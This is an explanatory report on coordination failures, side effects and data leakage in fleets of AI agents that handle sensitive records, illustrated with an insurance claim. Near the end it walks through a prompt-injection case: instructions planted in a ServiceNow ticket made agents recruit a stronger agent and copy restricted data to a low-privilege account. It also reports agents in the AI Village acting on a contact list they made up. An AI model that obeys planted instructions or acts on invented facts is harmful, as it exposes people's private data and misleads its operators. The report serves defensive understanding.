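# Managing fleets of AI agents that handle sensitive data: coordination, side effects and oversight

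## What is a fleet of AI agents, and how are fleets used?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step towards a goal, calls software to carry it out, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished the task or something stops it. A fleet is a large group of agents that are run by one organisation and can affect one another through messages, shared files or shared systems. Companies have begun to give agents access to customer records, internal documents and the systems that move money. Much of the difficulty in managing a fleet comes from what the agents pass to one another.

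In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that the loop distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program that calls a language model. They describe a harness around the model, which is software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back in as new text. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, and the Australian government's industry department paid for it.

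### One claim, three agents

An invented insurance claim illustrates the parts of a fleet. A woman breaks her wrist on a skiing holiday and sends her insurer a claim form, a hospital letter and an invoice for €1,840. The first agent to open the file is the orchestrator. An orchestrator is an agent, or an ordinary program, that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. This one lists three questions: whether the policy covers the injury, whether the invoice matches the treatment, and where the money should go. It then starts a second agent to read the medical papers and a third to deal with the payment. Both are sub-agents, which are agents started by another agent to do part of its task.

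A language model on its own only produces text. To open the hospital letter, the medical agent needs a tool, which is a function in other software that the agent can call to fetch a document, look up a patient, send an email or schedule a transfer. The records system also checks who is asking, so the agent presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity and carries a set of permissions.

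The medical agent compares the letter with the invoice and replies in one line that the claimant has a fractured wrist, the treatment matches and €1,840 is payable. This message is a handoff, which passes a task, a result or a piece of information from one agent to another. The orchestrator's original request was also a handoff. The payments agent receives the amount, reads the claimant's bank details and past payments, finds that the insurer has not already paid this invoice, and schedules the transfer. The recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results is called a trace. Someone could later use it to see that the payments agent looked at eleven past payments before it scheduled the transfer.

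If the insurer has 400 such claims open at once, it has three agent designs and 1,200 running agents. Reid and colleagues treat each running copy, or instance, as an agent with its own context (the text the model is working from). That seems right, since the copy working on one claim has no information about another claim unless something passes it on. But not all published counts of agents use this method, so they are hard to compare.

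Least privilege is the rule that each agent gets access only to what its task needs. The medical agent should be able to read this woman's hospital letter, but not her bank details or anybody else's letter.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. A forged hospital letter might contain an order to approve the claim in full, printed in white type on a white page. The model would receive that order in the same stream of text as its genuine instructions.

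### Which data is sensitive

The claim file holds personal data, such as a diagnosis, a home address and bank account details. The agents also handle commercial data, such as the amount below which the insurer pays claims without dispute and the rates it has negotiated with a hospital. A dishonest claimant would like to know the payment threshold, and a competitor would like to know the rates. The third kind is security data, which is anything that would help an outsider get into the systems, such as credentials.

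Agents routinely read support tickets, which can contain credentials. For example, an employee who cannot log in might paste her password into a ticket and a technician might reply with a temporary key, and both could stay there for years. Reid and colleagues describe help-desk agents that classify incoming tickets, route them to the right team, and handle password resets and access requests on their own. A leaked diagnosis can do great harm to one person, but a leaked credential may give access to the system that holds everyone's diagnoses.

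Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes one way to classify data by sensitivity. Microsoft sells the tools involved, so the document is partly an advertisement, but it also describes what the company's own IT department does. Files and the places that hold them carry one of four labels. "Highly confidential" material is only for named recipients, "confidential" material has a limited distribution, "general" material is open to any employee, and "public" material is open to anyone. Software scans for stray credentials and alerts staff, who then apply a stricter label or make the employee fix the problem.

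The scheme is sensible but limited, because its labels attach to files and folders, while sensitivity often depends on which data are combined. Microsoft gives postal codes as an example of "general" data, but a postal code combined with a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify a patient. Microsoft also ties the access of its simplest, read-only agents to the identity of whoever built them, so an agent cannot read more than its builder could. This is much looser than least privilege. A claims manager can open thousands of files, but an agent she builds to summarise one of them does not need access to the others.

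### Many agents, fewer connected ones

Many large firms now make serious use of AI agents, but few have deliberately connected their agents to one another. Published figures often don't separate the two groups.

In the best-known survey, McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents at firms with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning it had moved past experiments and pilots. That share was 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller firms, it stayed at 22 per cent. McKinsey defines an agent as a system that plans and executes several steps of a workflow by itself, which is close to the loop described above, so respondents were supposed to leave out simple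 chatbots.

Within any one department the numbers are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12 per cent of all respondents said they were scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any department. Knowledge management, the work of organising and retrieving a company's internal documents, came second at 11 per cent, and manufacturing came last at 3 per cent. The knowledge management figure matters here because those agents' main job is to read internal documents. The 40 per cent figure does not show whether a firm's agents have anything to do with one another, since it could include a firm with hundreds of agents that never touch the same file.

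In a newer survey commissioned by Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and running AI systems, 685 chief information officers in eight countries reported how many agents their organisations ran. According to The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026), 9 per cent on average said more than 500. The share was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 15 per cent.

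In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published measurements meant to show outsiders how fast AI development is moving. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. Because this figure counts agents running at the same time, it is comparable to the insurer's 1,200 rather than its three. It may not be comparable to Dataiku's 500, depending on what the chief information officers were counting. It is also not a count of agents linked to one another, though Anthropic said it designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which suggests that it expects at least some of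 them to interact.

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, and concluded that deliberate coordination between agents was rare as of mid-2026. Organisations had several agents but were not building systems out of them, and the researchers had yet to see an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. They thank ten people for these consultations, so "rare" is an informed impression rather than a measured rate.

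Their main exception was coding. Commercial coding tools do run worker agents in parallel under an orchestrator, each on a part of the problem. Reid and colleagues also explain that agents do well in software because a program can check the output and errors show up quickly, neither of which is true of a legal opinion. Use of coding agents is also growing fast. Anthropic, which sells a product in this market, says the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

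The figure of 30,000 agents is therefore consistent with the near-absence of coordination. Anthropic's agents do research and engineering, which largely fall under the exception, and an AI laboratory is a very unusual user of agents. Its figure shows that one organisation can already run that many agents, but it does not predict how many an insurer's claims department will run.

Two surveys asked whether companies' agents were connected, and in both only a minority said they were. Deloitte, another consultancy that advises on AI, questioned 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 15 per cent had "scaled, orchestrated" deployments of several agents, 43 per cent were expanding their use and 42 per cent were testing small numbers. Those shares add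 up to 100, leaving no room for companies without agents, so the 15 per cent is probably a share of adopters, not of all businesses. The figure is also self-reported, and might well include firms whose programmers use a coding tool that starts its own worker agents.

The other figure is for agents, whereas Deloitte's is for companies. It comes from a press release by Leah, which sells agents to large companies, about research by the market analysts IDC among more than 400 decision makers in legal, procurement, finance and supply-chain work. Two-thirds of organisations had agents in production, but only 29 per cent of the agents interacted with each other. Leah says organisations will need to close this gap, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells coordinated agents. In the same research, 79 per cent of organisations said their tools for discovering unsanctioned agents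 were missing or not working well. This should lower confidence in counts, including Dataiku's, that rely on asking managers how many agents they have.

The customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues did find are simple. A router agent passes a query and its entire original context to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time. Reid and colleagues point out that this leaves little room for miscommunication. However, passing on the full context can expose sensitive data to agents that don't need it. If the insurer built its claims system this way, the payments agent would receive the hospital letter along with the amount, which would violate least privilege at the first handoff.

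### What the links change

Agents can also affect one another without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues note that assistants working for different people in one organisation may meet in shared documents, calendars and codebases. That is enough to make them a fleet, so a company can create one by buying every employee an assistant. A question about "orchestrated" deployments would miss such a fleet. Even when a company does coordinate its agents, a single orchestrator may not oversee them all. Using survey data from the trade publication VentureBeat, Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms, partly because buyers do not fully trust any one vendor. Agents on separate platforms can still open the same customer record.

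A sceptic might say that offices have always worked like this. People rely on each other's notes, the notes are sometimes wrong, and organisations have learned to cope. Reid and colleagues grant a good part of the point. Narrow permissions, audit trails, and the rule that nobody both initiates and approves a payment all carry over from human organisations to agents. Other things do not carry over. A mistake can run through several agents before a person has read the first message. And copies of one design share its flaws. If the medical agent misreads a certain hospital's letterhead as an approval stamp, all 400 copies will misread it, where 400 human clerks would not. (That problem needs no links at all, only copies. Links then carry each copy's mistake onwards.)

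Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a structured request, a message in plain language or a file that both can read and write. Once agents are linked, testing them one at a time covers only part of what can happen. The insurer's payments agent might schedule a thousand transfers correctly in tests where every amount it receives is correct. If the medical agent later writes €18,400 instead of €1,840, the payments agent will process the amount just as it did in the tests, and the claimant will receive ten times what she was owed. Inspecting the payments agent alone would not have revealed the error. The insurer can at least inspect and change all three agents because it runs them all, but it can't do so when one of them belongs to a hospital or a bank.

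## How do the agents coordinate, and how does coordination fail?

Coordination means deciding which agent does which part of a task, in what order and with what information. An orchestrator made these decisions for the insurer's three agents. Companies also run agents in a fixed sequence, start them in response to events in a business system, or let them work side by side on the same files. These arrangements differ in which agent, if any, can see enough of the work to notice that two parts contradict each other.

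### An orchestrator with workers

Workers under an orchestrator exchange messages only with it, so no other agent sees all the work, and even the orchestrator sees mostly summaries. The insurer's orchestrator receives a line stating that €1,840 is payable, and it can't tell whether that is right unless it opens the invoice itself. Errors can enter when the orchestrator leaves a question unassigned or words an instruction badly, when a worker misreads a document, or when the orchestrator merges two answers even though they conflict.

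There is some evidence that an orchestrator catches omissions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on the same tasks. The rate of context omission, which is failure to use a fact that came up earlier in the work, was between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent for single agents and 8.3 per cent for teams with an orchestrator. The orchestrated teams needed an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents.

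In many products, the worker agents aren't told that an orchestrator exists. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether this matters. Each of 365 runs put five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a group. Some groups had a visible leader among the five, some had a hidden coordinator whose summaries reached the other copies as updates to team policy, and some had no leader. Some groups discussed an ethical dilemma under pressure, and others reviewed a software specification, usually with three planted errors.

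In the dilemma, an index built from private monologue and keyword counts was nearly one standard deviation higher under a hidden coordinator than under a visible leader. In groups with long ethical instructions, private monologue made up 44 per cent of the hidden coordinators' actions, against 11 per cent of their workers' actions. Fukui calls this pattern dissociation and treats it as a safety risk, which goes well beyond the data. The coordinator's prompt stated that its messages were not directly visible to the others, so the model may have shifted from public talk to private notes simply because it was following its prompt. The comparison of coordinators with workers was exploratory, and the main results come from one model.

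The software reviews showed no effect of group structure, as every group given planted errors found at least one. A small pilot with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, is more useful to a company choosing its worker agents. Over three rounds, the share of runs that found any error fell from 89 to 62 to 11 per cent. The pilot had only 26 runs, but Fukui's advice to test a cheaper model inside the team before relying on it seems sound.

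### A fixed pipeline

In a fixed pipeline, a programmer decides the order of the steps in advance. The insurer could send every claim through a reading agent, then a coverage agent, then a payments agent, with ordinary software passing each agent's output to the next. The fixed order makes the pipeline easy to predict and test, and it may be enough for most claims. But no agent keeps track of the whole claim, and the programmer planned only for the cases she thought of. If a claim includes a duplicate invoice and no step compares invoices, the pipeline will miss the duplicate.

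An error can enter at any stage, and an early one tends to do the most damage because every later stage builds on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where a sequence of agents had to estimate a probability. Each stage appeared to do its job, but the later stages never checked that the earlier ones had found any substantive evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident estimate anyway.

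### Agents triggered by events

Agents can also start work without anyone asking. For example, a factory machine overheats and its sensor sends an alarm. Ten minutes later, a technician files a maintenance request for the same machine. Two agents may now be investigating the same fault, each with only some of the facts.

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) studied this problem at SAP, a business software company. Its simulation had 208 scenarios with 393 events, based on sanitised descriptions of company workflows. An orchestrator had to find the right specialist agents in a register that listed fewer than ten agents, 20 to 80 agents, or 200. The specialists were language models that gave their prepared answers only if the request identified the right machine, order or customer.

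The researchers compared two orchestrators. One planned a graph of steps in advance and revised it when a step failed. The other used ReAct, which chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. On simple tasks, which needed one to three specialist agents, the two systems delivered 91 to 96 per cent of the expected answer with the smallest register and 36 to 54 per cent with the largest. Picking three agents from 200 similar descriptions is probably harder than picking them from ten. But the registers came with different scenarios, so the results don't show how much of the difference was due to register size and how much to task difficulty.

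The researchers placed a task manager, a queue managed by a language model, in front of the orchestrator. For each event, the model either opens a new task or adds the event to an existing one, and assigns a priority. With 200 agents, the task manager raised the completeness of answers about related events from 34 to 57 per cent under ReAct and from 35 to 56 per cent under the planner. It also cut the average wait for urgent events from 107 to 56 seconds under ReAct and from 305 to 79 seconds under the planner.

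The queue is the only place where all the open work appears together. Errors enter the queue when the model merges two unrelated faults, splits one fault in two, or gives a fire alarm the priority of a routine check. The study's main score is poorly suited to catching a bad merge because it measures whether the expected pieces of the answer are present but does not deduct points for invented or irrelevant additions. An answer that mixed up two machines could therefore still score well.

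### Agents that meet only in shared files

A shared file can be the only link between two agents. For example, one agent changes a customer's address in the file, and an hour later another agent reads it and sends a cheque to the new address. Neither agent's instructions mention the other. No agent knows about the whole process, and often no person does either, because different departments set the agents up.

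*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists failures that studies of shared databases have documented among agents, including write conflicts, in which two agents change the same entry and one change is lost, and stale reads, in which an agent acts on an outdated copy. Database engineers have long had remedies for both, but they have no general remedy for an entry that is correctly formatted but has the wrong content.

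*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models produced such entries in a simulated company. An agent told to update an incident searched for it with the wrong kind of identifier, found nothing, and created a new incident. The next agent to look finds two records of the same incident and may be unable to tell which is right.

### What a free-text handoff leaves out

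When agents do exchange messages, they mostly write ordinary prose. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe this as lossy communication. The sender has to compress everything it has read into a short message, and the receiver can't recover what the sender left out.

Suppose the insurer's medical agent sends the payments agent this message: "Wrist fracture confirmed, treatment matches the invoice, €1,840 payable." The message reads well but omits the payee. The insurer owes the money to the claimant if she has already paid the hospital, and to the hospital if she hasn't. A clerk would probably ask which it is, but the payments agent has the claimant's bank details on file and may use them without asking.

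The same request can go out as a form with required fields:

| Required field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim number | 26-40817 |
| Invoice number | 5532 |
| Amount and currency | 1,840.00 EUR |
| Where the amount appears | Invoice, page 1 |
| Has the claimant already paid the hospital? | Unknown |
| Pay to | |

Ordinary software can refuse to deliver a form with an empty field, which exposes the gap before any money moves. The form needs to accept "unknown" as an entry, because otherwise the model has to put something in the field and may well guess. The form also has no field for the diagnosis, which keeps one piece of sensitive data from an agent that doesn't need it.

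A form can contain a misread €18,400 just as easily as a sentence can. But the form puts the amount in its own field, next to a reference to its source, so a simple program can compare it with the invoice much more easily than if the amount were in a sentence.

EntCollabBench, a simulated company built by Yu and colleagues, gives some idea of how often handoffs fail. It has eleven agents in six departments, and each agent can use only the systems its role requires. The human resources agent can't open an IT ticket, so it has to ask an agent that can. The researchers set 300 tasks and compared the agents' actions and database changes with a prepared solution. The best of twelve models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62 per cent of the tasks, compared with 53 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42 per cent for GPT-5.4.

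Individual agents did much better than that. With strong models, the average agent often got its own part right more than 80 per cent of the time. The losses came when the parts had to fit together. On 40 long office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78 per cent of the parts but only half of the whole tasks. The percentages are consistent with three parts per task. If each task did have three, at least 14 of the 20 failed tasks went wrong only in the last part, because a failure in one part counted as a failure in all the later ones.

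Yu and colleagues attribute many of these failures to handoffs between agents. Agents failed to send a request, sent it before the earlier work was ready, or asked another agent to publish an article without including the text. The knowledge-base agent performed worst of the office roles, largely because it often acted last. Its pass rate was considerably higher when a task started with it.

Required fields would have exposed the missing article. They would have helped less with another common failure, in which a model chose the right tool but entered the wrong status or put a name in the wrong field. The experiment did not compare forms with free text, so the case for forms rests only on the kinds of failure it found.

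### How a wrong statement gets accepted

An agent usually has little reason to doubt a message it receives. Wrong statements come in the same format as correct ones, and tone doesn't help tell them apart because, as Reid and colleagues point out, language models often misstate their confidence. If the agent builds on a wrong statement and passes the result along, it creates an error cascade.

The agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which several language-model agents work together towards a shared goal, acted for a time as if they had a contact list of 93 people, which they had made up. Repetition makes this kind of error harder to correct, because an agent that reads the conversation later finds several messages that mention the list and none that question it. An agent would discover the error if it tried to open the file, but it needs a reason to do so.

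*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known catalogue of such failures. Human experts examined traces from seven popular systems for building teams of agents and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. The first group comes from the design of the system, such as an agent disobeying the task specification. The second comes from misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another has told it. The third concerns verification, where the team checks its work badly or not at all.

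Published figures for this catalogue differ because the paper has changed over time. An early version covered a little over 200 tasks. The abstract of the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports more than 1,000 annotated traces, with the categories drawn from a close reading of 150. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports 1,642 traces, labelled by a language model. The often-quoted percentages are 41.8% for design, 36.9% for misalignment and 21.3% for verification. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* repeats them alongside a count of 200 traces, so they probably come from the early version.

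Those percentages are also shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often a team fails. The tasks were coding, mathematics and general assistance, and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The failure categories seem more reliable than the percentages, since later researchers have been able to use them on other systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that keep their information private from one another. Some of the earlier failure types, such as losing the conversation history, did not occur there. In both settings, though, some agents asked another for help and then did not use the answer.

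Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to measure how far errors spread. They report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work separately while a program joins their answers together, and of 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the text in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The paper also compares rates of failed tasks, and there teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, not 17 times.

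The figure of 17.2 could hardly be a ratio of failure rates. Suppose that *n* agents each do one part of a task, that each part is wrong with probability *p*, and that one wrong part spoils the result. The chance of at least one wrong part is at most *n* × *p*, so the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent does on one part. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives the same limit. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents, so the ratio could be at most four. With three agents that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the team fails in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent of cases, or 2.7 times as often as one agent. If an orchestrator catches half of the errors, the team fails in 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent of cases.

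On average, single agents completed 46.6 per cent of tasks, teams under an orchestrator 46.3 per cent, and separate agents 37.0 per cent. A checking step does seem to limit errors, but it affects finished work much less than the gap between the amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 suggests. Amplification did not significantly predict success by itself once the researchers accounted for their other measures.

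### False consensus

Extra reviewers can catch an unchecked error, unless they all make the same mistake. If three reviewers each err independently in 10 per cent of cases, the majority will be wrong in only 2.8 per cent. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong in 10 per cent, and its agreement will make the wrong answers look more reliable. This is false consensus, in which people mistake agreement caused by a shared flaw for independent confirmation.

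Different language models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models, they picked the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

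Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, and people would fall for it too. Whatever the cause, shared mistakes make a vote among models less reliable. Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Replacing two mediocre reviewers with two excellent ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing the reviewers' answers.

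*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger effect on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting could not identify which one. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the 15 included weaker models and nobody can be sure which model is best until the answers are scored. Still, a company with one clearly stronger model would have done better to use that model alone.

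Discussion between the agents doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* includes a case in which agents criticised each other's forecasts and a correct minority view disappeared. In tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, debating teams had the highest average success rate of any arrangement, at 47.7 per cent, but this was only about one point above a single agent. A small follow-up mixed models of different strengths and makers. Debating teams gained two points, mostly because of the stronger model, while teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model.

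The evidence available to a reviewer probably matters more than which company trained the reviewer. A second model that rereads the hospital letter is likely to repeat the first one's misreading, but a program that looks up the invoice in the hospital's billing system has evidence that the first agent lacked. In EntCollabBench, three models voted on whether each agent had passed, and the test subjects included close relatives of all three. This would be a poor design if the judges had only the agents' own accounts, but they also had the database changes and the prepared solution.

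### When one agent does better

Using a single agent for the whole job avoids many of these failures because there are no handoffs. In the most careful comparison so far, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

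On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with workers raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. One agent could read regulatory filings while another read the news and a third assessed operations, and none of them needed the others' results to begin. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time and teams between 17.0 and 34.6 per cent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory check to another, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up budget that the crafting agent needed.

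The researchers also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. It makes sense that an agent that does well alone has less to gain from help, but the exact threshold is uncertain. The researchers derive it from two estimates. One is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they describe the other as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect. Their own averages also include exceptions. On common office tasks, single agents succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time, yet debating teams reached 66.4 per cent. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time, and adding an orchestrator lowered that to 27.8 per cent. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately seems a better guide than any single percentage.

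The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it was small, at about 4,800 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per attempt, and teams use much of theirs on messages. A company willing to pay for more computing might get better results from a team than those reported here. The models are also older than those now in use. Since one agent can handle more tasks alone as models improve, newer models may well strengthen the case for using a single agent.

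For the insurer, agents can read the hospital letter and check the policy at the same time, while the payment depends on both. One good agent might handle the whole claim accurately enough, but it would need the diagnosis, the bank details and the power to move money in one context. Least privilege is a reason to divide the work even if that makes the result somewhat less accurate, as long as the agents don't pass each other the same data anyway.

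## How does sensitive data leak when each agent has valid access?

Splitting the work on a claim among three agents limits which files each one can open, but the agents still send each other messages. If the medical agent includes the diagnosis in its reply and the orchestrator forwards that reply to the payments agent, the diagnosis has leaked even though every access check passed.

### The right to read and the right to pass on

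Access controls determine whether an agent may open a record, but they usually don't restrict what it then does with the contents. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of research on agents and private data, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that an agent may have technical permission to share something that it should not share in a given situation. They take their terms for judging such cases from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004.

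Under this theory, information should move in ways that fit the setting where someone first shared it. Private information can therefore be shared appropriately, as when a patient wants her doctor to have her diagnosis. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a flow of information by five features: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the data moves. That condition usually includes the purpose. For example, the hospital sends the insurer a diagnosis on the understanding that the insurer will use it to settle the claim.

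Changing any one feature can make a proper flow improper. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient who expects a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to see their medical data. Purpose matters in the example from Mireshghallah and colleagues, where a healthcare provider breaches the norm if it gives an insurance company a patient's medical history for marketing. The letter about the broken wrist also goes to an insurance company, but nobody would object to its purpose.

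The theory doesn't supply the norms, however, so somebody has to write them down before software can apply them. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) invented workplace scenarios and labelled each fact by whether it should influence the task and which colleagues may see it. Human checkers agreed with the relevance labels in 86.5 per cent of cases and with the labels for who may see a fact in 80.6 per cent. These scenarios came with explicit decision rules, so a company should probably expect at least as much disagreement about its own, messier cases.

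### Four ways data spreads by accident

The simplest way for data to leak is through a context that holds two people's information. Suppose one agent handles messages from two insurance claimants in a single conversation. One asks when the insurer will pay for her wrist, and the reply mentions the other claimant's back operation. An access check can't catch this mistake because the agent has permission to read both files. This is called context leakage: information held for one person or purpose appears in work done for another. Reid and colleagues trace it partly to training, because most language models are trained on single-user conversations and get little practice tracking who may see what. They also cite evidence that models get worse at withholding information as a conversation grows longer, so a short test is likely to understate the risk.

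Excess detail in a handoff is harder to notice because the task usually still succeeds. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, an agent that schedules meetings needs to know that an employee is unavailable from ten to eleven, but not that she has a medical appointment. A model that writes in prose tends to include the reason too. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent produced a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, so a reviewer who read only the confirmation would have approved it.

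A call to an outside tool is also a handoff, and it can send data outside the organisation. In a sample of 100 scenarios for each of five models, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents sent unfiltered sensitive data to tools in 62 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

Data can leak by a third route even when no single message is improper. One agent may share a table that matches customer numbers to names, and another may share one that matches customer numbers to products. Neither table seems private, but anyone who joins them can see that a particular customer buys glucose monitors and so probably has diabetes. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil et al., 2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and studies it using similarly split tables.

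A limit on what each agent reveals doesn't solve this problem. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider a rule that every agent *i* must satisfy:

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

Here Oᵢ is what the agent sends on, Sᵢ is the secret it holds, and I is mutual information, which measures how much a reader of Oᵢ learns about Sᵢ. The number εᵢ is the agent's allowance. Their analysis shows that a pipeline can stay within every allowance and still leak far more at the end, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier agents sent. The two tables are a harder case because neither agent holds the fact that a named customer has diabetes, so that fact is not part of any agent's Sᵢ and no allowance applies to it.

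People could always have joined the tables by hand, but it took time and they had to know where to look. Kelly Herrell argues in Help Net Security's *What to do first when you get 90 days to secure AI* that this effort served as an unplanned security control, and that agents remove it. Herrell runs Nol8, a company that sells filters for the data going to agents, and offers no measurements. The argument still seems right for old ticketing systems and shared drives, where nobody ever decided who should be able to combine which data.

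Data also leaks from the copies that agents leave behind. Many agents have a memory, a store of notes that they can read in later sessions. A manager might ask a shared assistant to arrange cover for an employee, and the assistant might save a note that the employee is having chemotherapy until May. If a colleague asks in April who can take over the employee's project, the assistant may retrieve the note. A cache, which stores earlier answers for reuse, can also leak data if it matches requests by the question alone. Someone who asks the same question as a coworker may then get an answer drawn from the coworker's files.

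The insurer needs logs to find out what went wrong, but a full trace of the broken-wrist claim contains both the diagnosis and the bank details, which the division of work was meant to keep apart. Anyone who can read the log can see both. In the sample of tool calls above, sensitive data appeared more often in logs than in the calls themselves (85 per cent compared with 74 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). El Yagoubi and colleagues explain that the logs also recorded the model's reasoning, which could mention data that the model then left out of the call.

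### The confused deputy and ServiceNow's agents

All of these leaks can happen when everyone involved is honest. A dishonest person can also cause one on purpose by exploiting a confused deputy, which is an agent that uses its own permission for a requester who lacks it. For example, a claimant might write in his claim form a request for the amount below which the insurer pays without dispute. He can't open the insurer's internal rules, but the orchestrator can, and it might include the figure in its reply.

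AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, demonstrated the problem in ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for their help desks. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find one another and divide up a task. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, used an account with very few permissions to plant instructions in a support ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to process that ticket, the agent followed the planted instructions and recruited a second, more capable agent. Together they copied the contents of a restricted ticket into one that the low-level account could read, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

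Nothing stopped the agents because, by default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the text they are reading. The administrator could read the restricted ticket, so the agents could too.

The customer might not know that the agents were linked. According to AppOmni, agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel join the same team automatically, and publishing an agent makes it discoverable by default. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI".

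ServiceNow seems to have taken the same view. Costello writes that its security team confirmed the behaviour was intended and updated the documentation. In AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, he adds that the company said the system was operating "as designed", emailed customers about the risk and left the feature on by default. Both accounts come from Costello, whose employer sells a product for this problem.

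ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* tells developers that every agent and multi-agent workflow must have an access rule, that they can set which user each one runs as, and that multi-agent workflows start in "copilot" mode by default. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, quotes ServiceNow's distinction between who may find or start an agent and which data the agent can reach once started. None of these settings depends on who wrote the text the agent reads, which was what mattered in Costello's test.

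In copilot mode, a person presumably approves the steps. That would help, since Costello says such attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision. But the guide's default applies to workflows that a developer has assembled, and the agents in Costello's test found each other outside any workflow.

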